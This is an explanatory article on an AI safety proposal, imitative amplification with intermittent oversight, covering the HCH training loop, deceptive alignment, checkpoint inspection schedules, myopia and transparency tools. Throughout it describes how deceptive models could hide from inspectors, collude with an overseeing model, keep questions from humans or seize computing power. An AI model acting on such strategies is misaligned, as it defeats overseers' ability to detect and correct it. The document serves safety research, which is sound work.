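# Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight through transparency tools

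## The training loop: a model learns to imitate a human who consults it

Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight is a proposal for building an advanced AI system that answers questions. Developers train a model to give the answers a human would give with the model's help. The human then consults the improved model, and the developers train it again on the better answers that result. In each round, the human, with help from an earlier version of the model, looks inside the new one for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour.

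The description comes from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted it online in May 2020 and released it as a paper that December. It also describes ten other schemes, all of which assume that advanced AI will come from machine learning much like that of the time. Hubinger presents each scheme as his own version and warns that the ideas' originators might not endorse it. The warning matters here because the core idea is from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and he and Hubinger disagree about how far to rely on pure imitation.

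### Four criteria

Hubinger judges any proposal by four criteria. *Outer alignment* concerns the training objective, and whether we would like a model that really pursued it. "Maximise paperclips" fails because an AI that faithfully pursued it would do many things its owners never wanted. *Inner alignment* concerns the model that comes out of training, which may not pursue the training objective at all. Hubinger's example, from the Future of Life Institute's interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), is a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. It may have learned to seek the exit or to seek the arrow, and its behaviour is the same either way until someone moves the arrow, when it may navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

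The case that worries him most is *deceptive alignment*. Suppose the model's goal is to reach green arrows, and it can predict that training will change it if it heads for them. Its best plan is to walk to the exit during training and go after arrows once its developers deploy it. In *Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues trace the problem to a model that has learned what the training process rewards and what happens to models that score badly. Good behaviour during training is then no evidence of good goals, so the proposal includes inspecting the model's internals.

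*Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and *performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI for. Hubinger gives both the same standing as safety, arguing that building nothing is perfectly safe but leaves the world as dangerous as before.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

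People can train a model by demonstrating a task or by judging the model's attempts, but neither works once the task is too complicated for them to evaluate. To address this limit, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. In the *amplification* step, a human takes a problem slightly too hard for the current model, breaks it into pieces that the model can handle, and assembles the results. In the *distillation* step, developers train a model to produce the assembled answer directly, without the human. The improved model then helps the human with slightly harder problems. According to OpenAI, if all goes well, the result is an automated system that solves highly composite tasks even though nobody ever had a direct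 training signal for them.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, worked in a similar way. A slow search through possible moves, guided by a neural network, found better moves than the network could find alone. Training then taught the network to predict the search's result immediately, and the improved network guided a better search. But a game of Go has a winner, so the program always had an outside standard to learn from. Iterated amplification has no external reward, so its quality depends entirely on how well the human splits questions and recombines the answers. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviours efficiently in algorithmic environments. This is evidence that the loop can learn, but not strong evidence that it would work on open-ended questions for which human judgement is the only standard.

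Hubinger's proposal adds the inspection to the simplest form of distillation, in which the model learns to copy the answers that the human-plus-model team gives. In approval-based amplification, which Christiano and the research non-profit Ought later moved toward, the model learns to produce answers that the team rates highly.

### One round of training

Hubinger defines the amplification operator, Amp(M), as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. For example, if the question is whether a town should build a bridge, H might ask M what such bridges cost, how many people would cross it, and what the riverbed is like, then read the replies and write an answer. This whole process is one run of Amp(M). It takes longer than asking M directly, but produces a better answer if H chooses the sub-questions well.

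Training pushes M's unaided answer towards the answer Amp(M) gave. Hubinger has written the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$L(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\,\lVert M(x)-\mathrm{Amp}(M)(x)\rVert\,\big],$$

the average distance between the two answers over a set X of questions. With a language model, as he explains to the Future of Life Institute, the distance usually comes from probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, and training raises the probability of what the human actually wrote.

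M appears on both sides of that formula, so what the model is supposed to learn changes as it learns. Developers therefore work in rounds. At the start of round i, they freeze the current model M(i) and use Amp(M(i)) as a fixed *target*. Training towards it yields the next model, M(i+1) = train(M(i)). Amp(M(i+1)) then becomes the new target, and the overseer inspects the model when this change happens.

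Taken literally, the loop needs a person to write an answer to every training question, which would be impractically slow. Hubinger proposes letting the model stand in for H some of the time, more often where it is confident. His *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019) gives a detailed version. (IDA, for iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for Christiano's scheme.) The human either answers a question or writes two sub-questions. A second model, the adversary, predicts how good the first model's answers to those sub-questions are, and the procedure spends further effort on the sub-question with the worse predicted answer. Once the predicted quality passes a threshold, the model takes over from the human. Human labour therefore goes where the model is weakest, and Hubinger expects people to drop out of the loop fairly early, once the model has learned to split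 questions well.

He also said at the outset that this was not a design for an aligned general AI and that unsolved problems would stop it from working. One of these problems concerns the saving in labour. If the model and the adversary had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching a human.

Suppose, for example, that H always asks five sub-questions and that imitation is perfect. The untrained model M(0) is useless, so in the first round H works alone, and M(1) learns to answer as one person would. In the second round H puts five questions to M(1). The resulting answer combines the work of six people, H and the five imitated, and M(2) learns to give that answer unaided. In the third round H puts five questions to M(2), and each reply reflects six people's work, so H's answer combines the work of 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 people.

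| Model | What it imitates | People in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| M(1) | H alone | 1 |
| M(2) | H consulting M(1) | 6 |
| M(3) | H consulting M(2) | 31 |
| M(4) | H consulting M(3) | 156 |

After k rounds, the tree holds (5^k − 1)/4 people, or about 2.4 million after ten rounds. But M(4) still answers in a single pass, without asking sub-questions, and each of its training examples took one human and five calls to M(3) to produce. Beth Barnes, who has worked on these schemes, describes the same progression on the podcast AXRP (2021), with each new model imitating a tree one level deeper until one model represents an entire large tree.

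### HCH, the limit of the process

If training drives the loss to zero on every possible question, M and Amp(M) give the same answers everywhere. M is then a fixed point, M = Amp(M), which means that amplifying the model no longer changes its answers. Such a model answers as H would after consulting a model that answers as H would after consulting a model, and so on without end. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016), Christiano names this object HCH, an acronym that contains itself. In his example, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that replies exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine.

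Hubinger says that reaching HCH would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so nobody will ever build it. HCH is useful because it describes what the training pushes the model towards, so people can ask whether they would like that result.

Readers of Christiano's piece quickly noticed a gap in the definition. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, the tree never ends and no one does any work. Hugh has to answer what he can and send down only smaller questions. To prove a theorem, for example, he might reduce it to three lemmas and hand each to another Hugh, who may split it again. Even so, M = Amp(M) can have more than one solution. One reader suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. A machine that always gave this answer would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is not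 uniquely defined where chains of questions never end, and that somebody would have to rule out bad solutions by hand. Building upwards from M(1) removes part of the difficulty because, with perfect imitation, any question that Hugh can finish within k levels has one definite answer after k rounds. Questions that need more levels still depend on what the untrained M(0) contributed at the bottom.

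Christiano also distinguishes HCH from anything a real prediction algorithm P could produce. He writes HCHᴾ for P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The training loop builds HCHᴾ, which differs from P's prediction of HCH itself because P makes mistakes at every level of the tree, and the human at each level works from answers that already contain them.

### Whether HCH is aligned

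Hubinger's argument for the scheme depends on his definition of a loss function that is *outer aligned at optimum*, which means that every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. Such a model can still make honest mistakes, as HCH certainly would. No real training run reaches the optimum, but he thinks the optimum matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it hard. If the models with the lowest loss are safe, more optimisation at least moves towards safe models, though a model can still go wrong on the way.

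The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH, a tree made up only of humans. Hubinger argues that developers should be able to ensure that all the optimisation in the system comes from people who mean well, because developers choose and instruct those people. The corresponding tree for approval-based amplification has models throughout. Each model chooses the answer that will win the most approval from the human just below it, who judges with the help of an older model. Hubinger finds this tree much harder to vouch for. The comparison seems right, because one can at least reason about what a person would do with a question and five replies.

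One technical objection to the definition is that this kind of loss depends only on the model's answers. A model could give exactly HCH's answers while also hacking the computer it runs on, and it would still score perfectly, so strictly speaking no such loss is outer aligned. Hubinger replies that the model's output should include every channel through which it can affect the world. This saves the definition, but in practice developers will be comparing text, and they will have to rely on the inspection to catch anything else the model does.

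The dispute over HCH proper is about how reassuring it is that HCH consists only of humans. Human society also consists only of humans, and it regularly does things that no sensible individual would have chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, pressed this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), in which he and Christiano argue paragraph by paragraph. He used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a vast office whose staff each live for one day and pass notes to colleagues, with nobody understanding the whole. The name refers to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. The staff might start the day knowing arithmetic and be able to learn algebra by evening, while the office as a whole designs something with Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training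 neural networks that no one can follow without calculus. Even if the staff are all kind and honest, they cannot tell whether the design serves good or evil, because they do not understand it, so their kindness cannot influence the result.

Christiano accepted that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but he argued more narrowly that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures and does not appear just because a system is large. If the individual agents are free of harmful optimisation, and people can combine them in ways that add capability without adding harmful optimisation, the combination should be free of it too. He said the disagreement over whether people can do this is really about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Hubinger's answer is more direct. He would instruct the humans never to carry out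 an arbitrary program step by step without understanding it, so that the bureaucracy with a hidden machine inside it never forms.

Much then depends on the instructions, and critics have pointed out that the list of prohibited methods would have to grow. For instance, it would need to forbid searching through many possible texts for the one people find most convincing, because this brings back the approval-seeking that imitation was supposed to avoid. Some of the prohibited methods may also be what makes a large tree of people clever.

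Another danger is that a person somewhere in the tree may read a misleading philosophical argument, a threat, or some other input that turns them against the task, and may then pass it on. Even without an attacker, someone far down the tree could abandon a sub-question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. If the message is gripping enough, each reader sends it further up, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree many such messages would arise, and the ones that reached the top would be those people were most likely to repeat. This is the "memetic selection" that Hubinger wants to exclude when he says that all the optimisation should come from the humans.

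One defence restricts each person to very short messages, which leaves little room for an attack. But people who see only small parts of a problem can hardly do more than follow rules mechanically, so the hidden-machine worry returns. Hubinger doubts that a tree restricted in this way could accomplish much, and would rather filter the inputs. Attacks are somewhat limited because a message has to survive many retellings to spread. A finely tuned trick that stops working when a reader changes a few words will die out within a few levels, so whatever spreads will probably look more like an appealing bad idea than a hypnotic pattern, though such an idea is also harder to filter.

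The objection that changed Hubinger's view most was that caution can limit what HCH can do. Anyone can make HCH safe by telling its members to answer simple arithmetic questions and refuse everything else, so calling it aligned means little without saying how capable it has to be. Hubinger called this a good point and said instead that HCH built from actual humans with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. Christiano had noticed years before that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests, and he left open whether a prudent person could achieve both capability and alignment. Some instructions probably make a tree of humans safe, but nobody has shown that a tree under those instructions can do what people want from advanced AI.

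### Imperfect copies

The argument so far concerns a tree of real people, but training produces imitations of them, and Yudkowsky's deepest objection is to these imitations. He grants that an exact imitation would be a real advance. When an ordinary optimiser produces a program to solve a Rubik's Cube, tests can confirm that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as sending out phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's motives. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gives this as his reason for finding the approach exciting.

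He does not think anyone will get exact copies in time. Imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, imitating a Go master's style so well that a scholar could not tell the difference takes more skill than beating the master. A system able to copy a person exactly would already have to be dangerously intelligent, and its makers would need some other way to control it. Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on how it differs from the original. A copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise identical would be fine, but a copy that convinces human judges could still have flaws they cannot see.

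Amplification then compounds the faults. M(2) imitates a human who relied on M(1), M(3) imitates a human who relied on M(2), and Yudkowsky asks for some reason to believe that goodness survives imitations of imitations. As a rough illustration, if each imitated person in the 156-person tree independently goes wrong one time in a hundred, all of them get it right on only about one question in five. This estimate is too pessimistic in that humans in the loop will catch some errors, but too optimistic in that the imitated people are all the same model and so share any blind spots.

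Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his approach does not depend on it. He wants copies that may be worse than the original at the task but are no more dangerous, and he relies on a stronger overseer with insight into the weaker model's thinking to keep them that way. Hubinger, replying to Yudkowsky in a later discussion, conceded more. He thinks a model that is only guaranteed to behave like the person it copies is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe even to train, since it may be pursuing some other goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. He also thinks that sincerely wanting to imitate would not be enough to make a model safe, because most kinds of agent that want this would have reason to seize more computing power to imitate better. He still believes that some fairly simple kinds of agent would imitate safely. The imitation loss cannot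 distinguish them from unsafe ones because it measures only how close the answers are, so he has the overseer look inside the model every time the target changes.

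## The inspections: an earlier version of the model helps examine the new one

Even a model trained only to copy people may need inspecting, for reasons that David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, explained in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning, which means picturing outcomes and choosing actions that lead to the ones they want. A flexible model that copies those decisions well has presumably learned something like the process behind them, so it may contain a planner of its own. The imitation loss doesn't determine that planner's goal, so the model could be deceptively aligned.

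Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the fullest case against this worry in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person, and they argue that advanced imitators should be good ones. They reply to Krueger that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to notice that the people in its data don't plan that way.

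Cohen and Hutter also argue directly against deceptive alignment. A deceptive planner has to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its answers in training affect how training changes it, and that its later answers will affect the world. They see little reason for an imitator to acquire these beliefs. A planner that exists because it helps predict an answer only has to understand the computation that produces the answer, and that computation ends before the next update to the model. If a deceptive planner did appear, they expect training to gradually remove it. Some other part of the model must work out what a human would say, and during training the planner only has to approve the result. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should put the planner's parameters to better use. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because the planner and the imitating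 part could share parameters in some architectures.

The argument from human history is weaker under amplification. After ten rounds in the earlier example, the model imitates the joint work of 2.4 million people, and nobody knows what such a group would do. One critic similarly argues that there are no data on how a person would behave after suddenly acquiring the power to dominate everyone else. The argument also covers only pure imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that leading language models are reinforcement learning agents, trained to earn reward with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive model. They show that this penalty does not reliably keep the agent's behaviour safe.

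In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger puts the chance that scaling up predictive training causes catastrophic misalignment by itself at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. He expects such training to produce a predictor rather than an agent, and says that experience with larger models has borne this out. This low estimate makes pure imitation a good place to start, but a few percent chance of catastrophe is still high enough to justify inspections.

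### Who inspects whom, and when

Training produces a new model, M(i+1). Before anyone builds the next target from it, the human H examines it with the help of the previous model, M(i). In Hubinger's proposal, H and M(i) use transparency tools and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. H can split the examination into smaller questions, as with any other hard question. For instance, H can ask M(i) what one part of the network computes, or whether an answer would change if the new model predicted that nobody was checking.

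Attacks alone would not be enough. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Christiano's example of a deceptive model that could behave perfectly until its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had then factored. No tester could write that input, but someone might publish the factors after deployment. An overseer who can look inside the model has at least some chance of noticing that its behaviour depends on the factors.

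If the new model passes, Amp(M(i+1)) becomes the target for the next round. If it fails, the developers fix the problem or look for another approach, but they do not train the model on the verdict. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, calls this kind of check a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot, because developers can throw the model away and start again.

The overseer also has to reject models by default, passing one only if it is transparent enough that the overseer would have seen any bad behaviour. A deceptive model then has to convince the overseer that it is safe, which is harder than leaving the overseer unsure. But many harmless models will also fail because nobody can understand them well enough.

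The timing matters because a model that has become deceptive may start to hide it. Hubinger's 2019 version of the procedure tries to inspect the model before it can do so successfully. Let r be the smallest number of training steps after which a model could fool the overseer into passing it. The model may turn bad sooner, as long as the overseer can still tell. Starting from a trusted model M(i), H and M(i) inspect the new model by step i + r − 1. If they find a problem, they use binary search, which halves the range of possible steps each time, to find where it began. The developers then go back to the checkpoint just before it and retrain to avoid the problem.

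Suppose M(0) is trusted, r is 17, and the developers have saved checkpoints 1 to 16. Unknown to them, the model turned bad at checkpoint 11.

| Checkpoint inspected | Verdict | Where the first bad checkpoint must be |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | fails | 1–16 |
| 8 | passes | 9–16 |
| 12 | fails | 9–12 |
| 10 | passes | 11–12 |
| 11 | fails | 11 |

After the last checkpoint fails, four more inspections are enough to find the first bad checkpoint, and the developers retrain from checkpoint 10. The search relies on a model staying bad once it has turned bad. If a problem appeared at checkpoint 5 and was gone by checkpoint 8, the search would miss it.

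The more serious weakness is that the search starts only if checkpoint 16 fails its inspection, and checkpoint 16 has had the most time to learn to hide. If it passes when it should have failed, nobody looks at checkpoint 11, where the deception was new and perhaps easy to see, and the deceptive model goes on to help build the next target and inspect its successor. Inspecting all 16 checkpoints would be safer, but it would take 16 inspections in every good round instead of one.

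The procedure prevents this only if the developers know r or a number safely below it, but nobody has a way to calculate r. Hubinger relies on training being slow and continuous, so that some earlier model, with a human's help, can always oversee the current one. A critic replied that people sometimes see where a line of improvement is heading and jump straight there, and that a future training method might do the same. When asked in 2019 what looking for attacks would consist of, Hubinger said this was the hard part and still very open.

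### A stronger overseer may still miss things

Hubinger claims the schedule guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate. This is true almost by construction, because Amp(M(i)) is both the target and the overseer for M(i+1).

But the guarantee compares the overseer with the target, while the overseer has to inspect the model, which Hubinger acknowledges can end up stronger than its target. In the earlier example, M(4) has to match in a single pass what H produced with five calls to M(3). To do that, it may have to find a shorter route to the answer, which may also work on questions that H and M(3) get wrong. Hubinger thinks the scheme would take too many resources without this kind of compression, so developers can't simply forbid it.

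An overseer stronger than the model might still not find what it is looking for. A much better programmer could read a million lines of code for a week and miss a flaw that a mediocre programmer had hidden there. Hubinger calls the relative difficulty of hiding and finding such flaws the offence-defence balance, and expects it to depend on the transparency tools. He is more hopeful about inspecting a model's internals than about watching its behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly during an evaluation, but is not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about pretending.

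If H consulted the new model, the overseer would have access to everything that model knows, but a deceptive model would be helping to judge itself. The old model is easier to trust, but it may lack knowledge that the new one has just gained and could use to hide deception. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* recommends using the old model, along with a record of how the new one developed, so that the overseer can check whether any part of the new model emerged during training for the purpose of deception.

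### Can the helper be trusted?

Soon after Hubinger posted the proposal, a reader described how the earlier model could become deceptive while inspecting the new one. The new model, M(t), suddenly realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human asks the earlier model, M(t−1), to help examine it. While studying M(t), M(t−1) discovers that its own goals also differ from the human's and decides to hide this too. The inspection then reports no problem, even though both models are deceptive.

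Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem. He replied that M(t−1) was already misaligned before the realisation, since it was behaving well only because it had not yet realised this. His 2019 work calls this *suboptimality alignment*, where a model looks aligned because of some gap in its reasoning or knowledge. He said the overseer should have caught M(t−1) at the previous inspection, but accepted that this could be quite difficult.

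This reply makes the overseer's job much larger, because the overseer has to find no deception in the model and also establish that none would appear if the model had more time to think or learned something new about its situation. The same problem applies to M(t−2), which helped inspect M(t−1) and might have had the same gap. The chain of inspections therefore has to start with a model that people can trust without another model's help.

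Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* that a model at the start of training can't help with inspections because it can't yet write a sentence. It is still a "random soup of tensors", the arrays of numbers that make up a neural network. Transparency tools find no features in it because it has none, and attacks produce only random text. Developers must therefore train the model for a while before any inspection means much, and something could go wrong during that time.

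One reader answered Barnett by citing scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a model's ability to its size and training. A fully trained smaller model is about as capable as a larger one partway through training, so developers could use the smaller or previous model to oversee the new one from the start. Another reader suggested that the overseer might only need to show that the model is either random or hiding an extraordinarily sophisticated attack. It could then rule out the attack because the model has had so little training.

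The scaling-law reply deals with the practical difficulty, but someone must also inspect the smaller model. The same reader granted that it is hard to say where trust begins, and tentatively suggested humans with interpretability tools. Hubinger has also said that people would inspect the earliest models mostly by themselves. He considers the danger from predictive training low, which helps because predictive training would fill Barnett's gap. If it rarely produces a model with dangerous goals, the first useful helper will probably be safe, though this is a judgement about the odds, not the result of an inspection.

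### Myopia as something easier to check

Since deception may be very hard to find directly, Hubinger suggests that the overseer check for a simpler property that rules it out. His candidate is *myopia*, which means that the model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, rather than for the answer's consequences.

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger explains what an overseer might look for. He wants a property of the model's mechanism, because confirming a property of its behaviour would require testing every possible input. He assumes that a capable model will contain a search process that compares possible actions using an internal picture of the world. Myopia would then be a kind of "stop gradient", a machine-learning instruction that prevents training from adjusting anything through a particular part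 of a calculation. A myopic model's search would similarly stop at the current question, without trying to influence anything beyond it.

Hubinger thinks restrictions like this could be common, though they may sound unnatural. Someone who finds a mistake on a street map corrects the map and doesn't dig up the street. Similarly, an agent with goals in the world already tries to make its picture of the world accurate only by changing the picture, because it has no reason to change the world to fit.

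Myopia would remove the motive for deceptive alignment, because a model that gives no weight to anything after the current answer gains nothing by behaving well now to pursue another goal later. Myopia would also answer the chain-of-deception objection, since a truly myopic helper could learn everything M(t) knows and still have no reason to join the deception.

Requiring myopia would not by itself make a model safe. Hubinger would use it only with a training objective he already trusts, such as pure imitative amplification, and would add adversarial training to catch ordinary misalignment, like that of the maze-solver that learned to follow green arrows. A myopic model might also search for a strategy to follow and settle on one that isn't myopic, so the overseer would have to check that the model requires any strategy it produces to be myopic too.

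Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that myopia had the "wrong shape". In his view, models deceive because gaining power helps with almost any goal, so he would rather verify that a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger replied that in amplification myopia makes the model more capable. He gave the example of an imitator that cares about later rounds, when it will have to predict what H writes after consulting it. If it answers every sub-question with a blank, H has to work alone, and predicting one person is easier than predicting the combined work of six. A myopic model has no reason to make its future task easier in this way, so it tries to give the best answer it can.

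Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, raised a different doubt, about how short the system's time horizon would have to be. He wrote that a system that optimized only for the next second would use up all the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped in the second half. He also compared such restrictions to building a box around an AI, where the builders have to predict how something smarter than they are will respond to the obstacle.

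Hubinger's definition partly avoids Demski's example because it concerns the standard for choosing an answer and sets no time limit. But a model that wants only to match the target on this one question might benefit from seizing more computing power to answer it. Hubinger sees this danger in most agents that sincerely want to imitate. The stop gradient would have to block that too, so the overseer would need to know exactly where the stop gradient lies.

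Myopia gives the inspectors a clearer property to look for, but nobody yet knows how to check for it. When a reader asked whether myopia was a mathematical property that an algorithm could test for, or something a person would judge from the output of transparency tools, Hubinger said he did not know. He hoped it would be fairly easy to verify, and guessed that it would at least be easier than verifying that a model is not deceptive. He has also warned that without such a check, a capable model might only pretend to be myopic.

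### Training on the verdict

The next proposal on Hubinger's list keeps the imitation but removes the wait between inspections. It uses *relaxed adversarial training*, in which developers add the overseer's risk estimate to the training loss, so each update pushes the model to imitate well and to look safe to the overseer.

Ordinary adversarial training uses an adversary that finds inputs on which the model misbehaves, and then penalises the misbehaviour. It can't handle cases like RSA-2048, where nobody can write the input. Christiano's relaxation lets the adversary describe a situation without producing an example of it. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger approximates the risk by the worst such description α:

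$$P(\text{unacceptable})\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha).$$

The first factor is the chance that the situation arises in deployment, and the second is the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. If the overseer thought the model had a 1% chance of seeing the factors of RSA-2048 and a 30% chance of misbehaving if it did, that description would contribute a risk of 0.3%. The overseer is uncertain by default, so a model that nobody can understand gets a high penalty. Training therefore also pushes the model to become more transparent.

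Unlike intermittent oversight, this pressure acts throughout training, so it might steer the model away from deception before any appears. An inspection between rounds may come after the model has learned to hide its deception. But under constant pressure the model might learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe, a risk Hubinger recognises. The choice between the two schemes depends largely on whether training on the overseer's verdict makes models more transparent or better at hiding deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments in which training against a detector often taught models to evade it, though some training settings prevented this.

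Intermittent oversight reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because developers who retrain until a model passes still select for models that pass. Suppose an inspection passes every safe model and catches nine in ten deceptive ones. If half of all retrained models are deceptive, about one in eleven of those that pass will be deceptive. If 95% are deceptive, about two in three of those that pass will be. Repeated retraining is therefore reasonable only if the developers have fixed whatever was producing deceptive models.

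Readers of Hubinger's 2025 essay disagreed about the same choice. One thought developers should never train against signals from a model's internals, and should use them only to decide when to roll a model back. Another replied that rolling back also optimises against the check, and that the options differ only in how much pressure they put on the model to hide. In this reader's view, putting the detector in the loss creates the most pressure, trying different training methods and keeping those that set it off least creates less, and working out what went wrong before changing the training creates the least of the three. The reader would use many detectors, train on almost none of them, and keep the best ones only for raising the alarm. Hubinger's 2020 proposal doesn't set aside a separate check in this way, since developers use the same overseer's verdicts to decide which models to discard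 and to certify the model they keep.

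## What transparency tools must show, and what they show today

An inspection that finds nothing wrong is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a probability p that the new model is deceptive, and has tools that catch a deceptive model with probability d and never raise a false alarm. If the tools find nothing, the probability of deception becomes

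$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

If the prior probability p that a model is deceptive is 10%, finding no deception with tools that catch half of all deceptive models lowers it to about 5%. With tools that catch 99%, it falls to about 0.1%. If the model is so opaque that the tools could not have caught any deception, the detection rate d is zero and the probability stays at 10%, so the model fails even if it is perfectly honest.

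In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger splits this standard into two conditions. First, no unsafe model can convince the overseer that it is safe. Second, some safe, capable model can convince the overseer, and training can find that model without too much difficulty. The first condition is more manageable, because the overseer starts out uncertain and only has to stay that way. He thinks the second is the most critical, because the overseer can't become highly confident without understanding a great deal about the model.

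Testing behaviour doesn't give that confidence. Suppose a model has answered n test questions acceptably and will answer m more from the same source after deployment. If the overseer had no idea beforehand how often the model misbehaves, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer is m/(n + m + 1). After a million acceptable test answers, the risk is about 1% over the next ten thousand questions and about 50% over the next million. These figures also assume that the model can't distinguish test questions from deployment questions, which a deceptive model would try to do.

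### Four things to find out about a model

Hubinger's 2019 analysis lists four kinds of information that the tools should provide. Suppose M has advised the town to build its bridge. H would want to know:

- what M knows, including anything that shaped the advice without appearing in it, such as a report that the riverbed is unstable;
- what drives M's decisions, so that H can see if M gives honest advice only when it expects someone to check;
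- what M would do on inputs that nobody can construct;
- what M is aiming at, which means the criterion it uses if it searches among possible answers or strategies.

The model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 shows why inputs that nobody can construct matter. Checking whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048 is easy, but finding them is extremely hard, so nobody can trigger the misbehaviour. A tool that only showed how the network handles ordinary inputs would miss the danger, because the check always fails on them. The overseer would have to find the part of the network that does the check and see that the model's behaviour depends on it. It might then be possible to force the check to succeed and watch what the model does.

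Other triggers could be simpler, such as a date later than anything in the training data. A worse trigger would be something that, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, may not exist, because the overseer then couldn't even prove that the trigger was possible. Hubinger points out that a condition can affect the model's behaviour only if the model can recognise it, which limits the search. An overseer who knows everything the model knows would therefore have a real chance of thinking of the relevant conditions. But the previous model, which helps the overseer here, may lack some of that knowledge.

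### The ladder of transparency problems

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger arranged the problems researchers would have to solve into eight levels. He expects progress on the higher levels to depend on progress on the lower ones.

He distinguishes *best-case* from *worst-case* transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a part of a model and understanding it, such as working out what one component of a language model does. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether any part of it plans to deceive. Safety mostly requires worst-case transparency, because a dangerous process could be in a part nobody has understood, or could arise from the way several well-understood parts work together.

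He also distinguishes inspecting a finished model from understanding how training produced it. Researchers have found, for example, that standard language models change suddenly early in training, when they develop components that continue repeated patterns. He separates deceptive models from non-deceptive ones as well, because a deceptive model may try to evade the tools.

Finally, a tool may or may not be *robust to training*. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about them; otherwise, it may still care in a way the tool doesn't detect.

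| What the tools cover | Inspect a finished model | Understand its training | Stay accurate when developers train on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The whole model, if it is not deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Hubinger gives inspecting a deceptive model no rung of its own because he suspects it is possible only if someone has watched training closely enough to see the model planning to hide. In 2022 he thought that rung 1 mainly needed more researchers and automation. He called progress on rung 3 essentially nonexistent and found little work on rung 4.

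He considers rung 7 harder than rung 6, although gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model during training, has more direct access to the model's internals than the model itself does. Gradient descent takes small local steps that people might learn to follow, whereas a deceptive model could be as clever as a person. The model wouldn't need to know how the tools work, because it could resolve to behave well and not think about deception until something very unusual happens. *Transparency Trichotomy*, an essay that builds on Hubinger's 2019 analysis, similarly predicts more trouble from a deceptive model than from the training process. It adds that tools that scale easily are more likely to rely on rough proxies, which makes them easier to fool.

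### Which rungs this proposal needs

If the inspections come early enough, the proposal needs rung 4. The overseer has to show that something is absent from the entire model, but the model isn't working against the tools. Rung 5 would also help, since developers who know why a fault appeared have a better idea of how to retrain the model. If the inspections come too late, the proposal needs rung 7.

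A clean result from rung 4 tools could come from a harmless model or from a deceptive one that the tools can't handle, and they can't show which. The proposal avoids this problem by starting from a trusted model and inspecting its successor before the successor could have learned to fool the overseer. Rung 4 tools are then enough if the developers time the inspection correctly.

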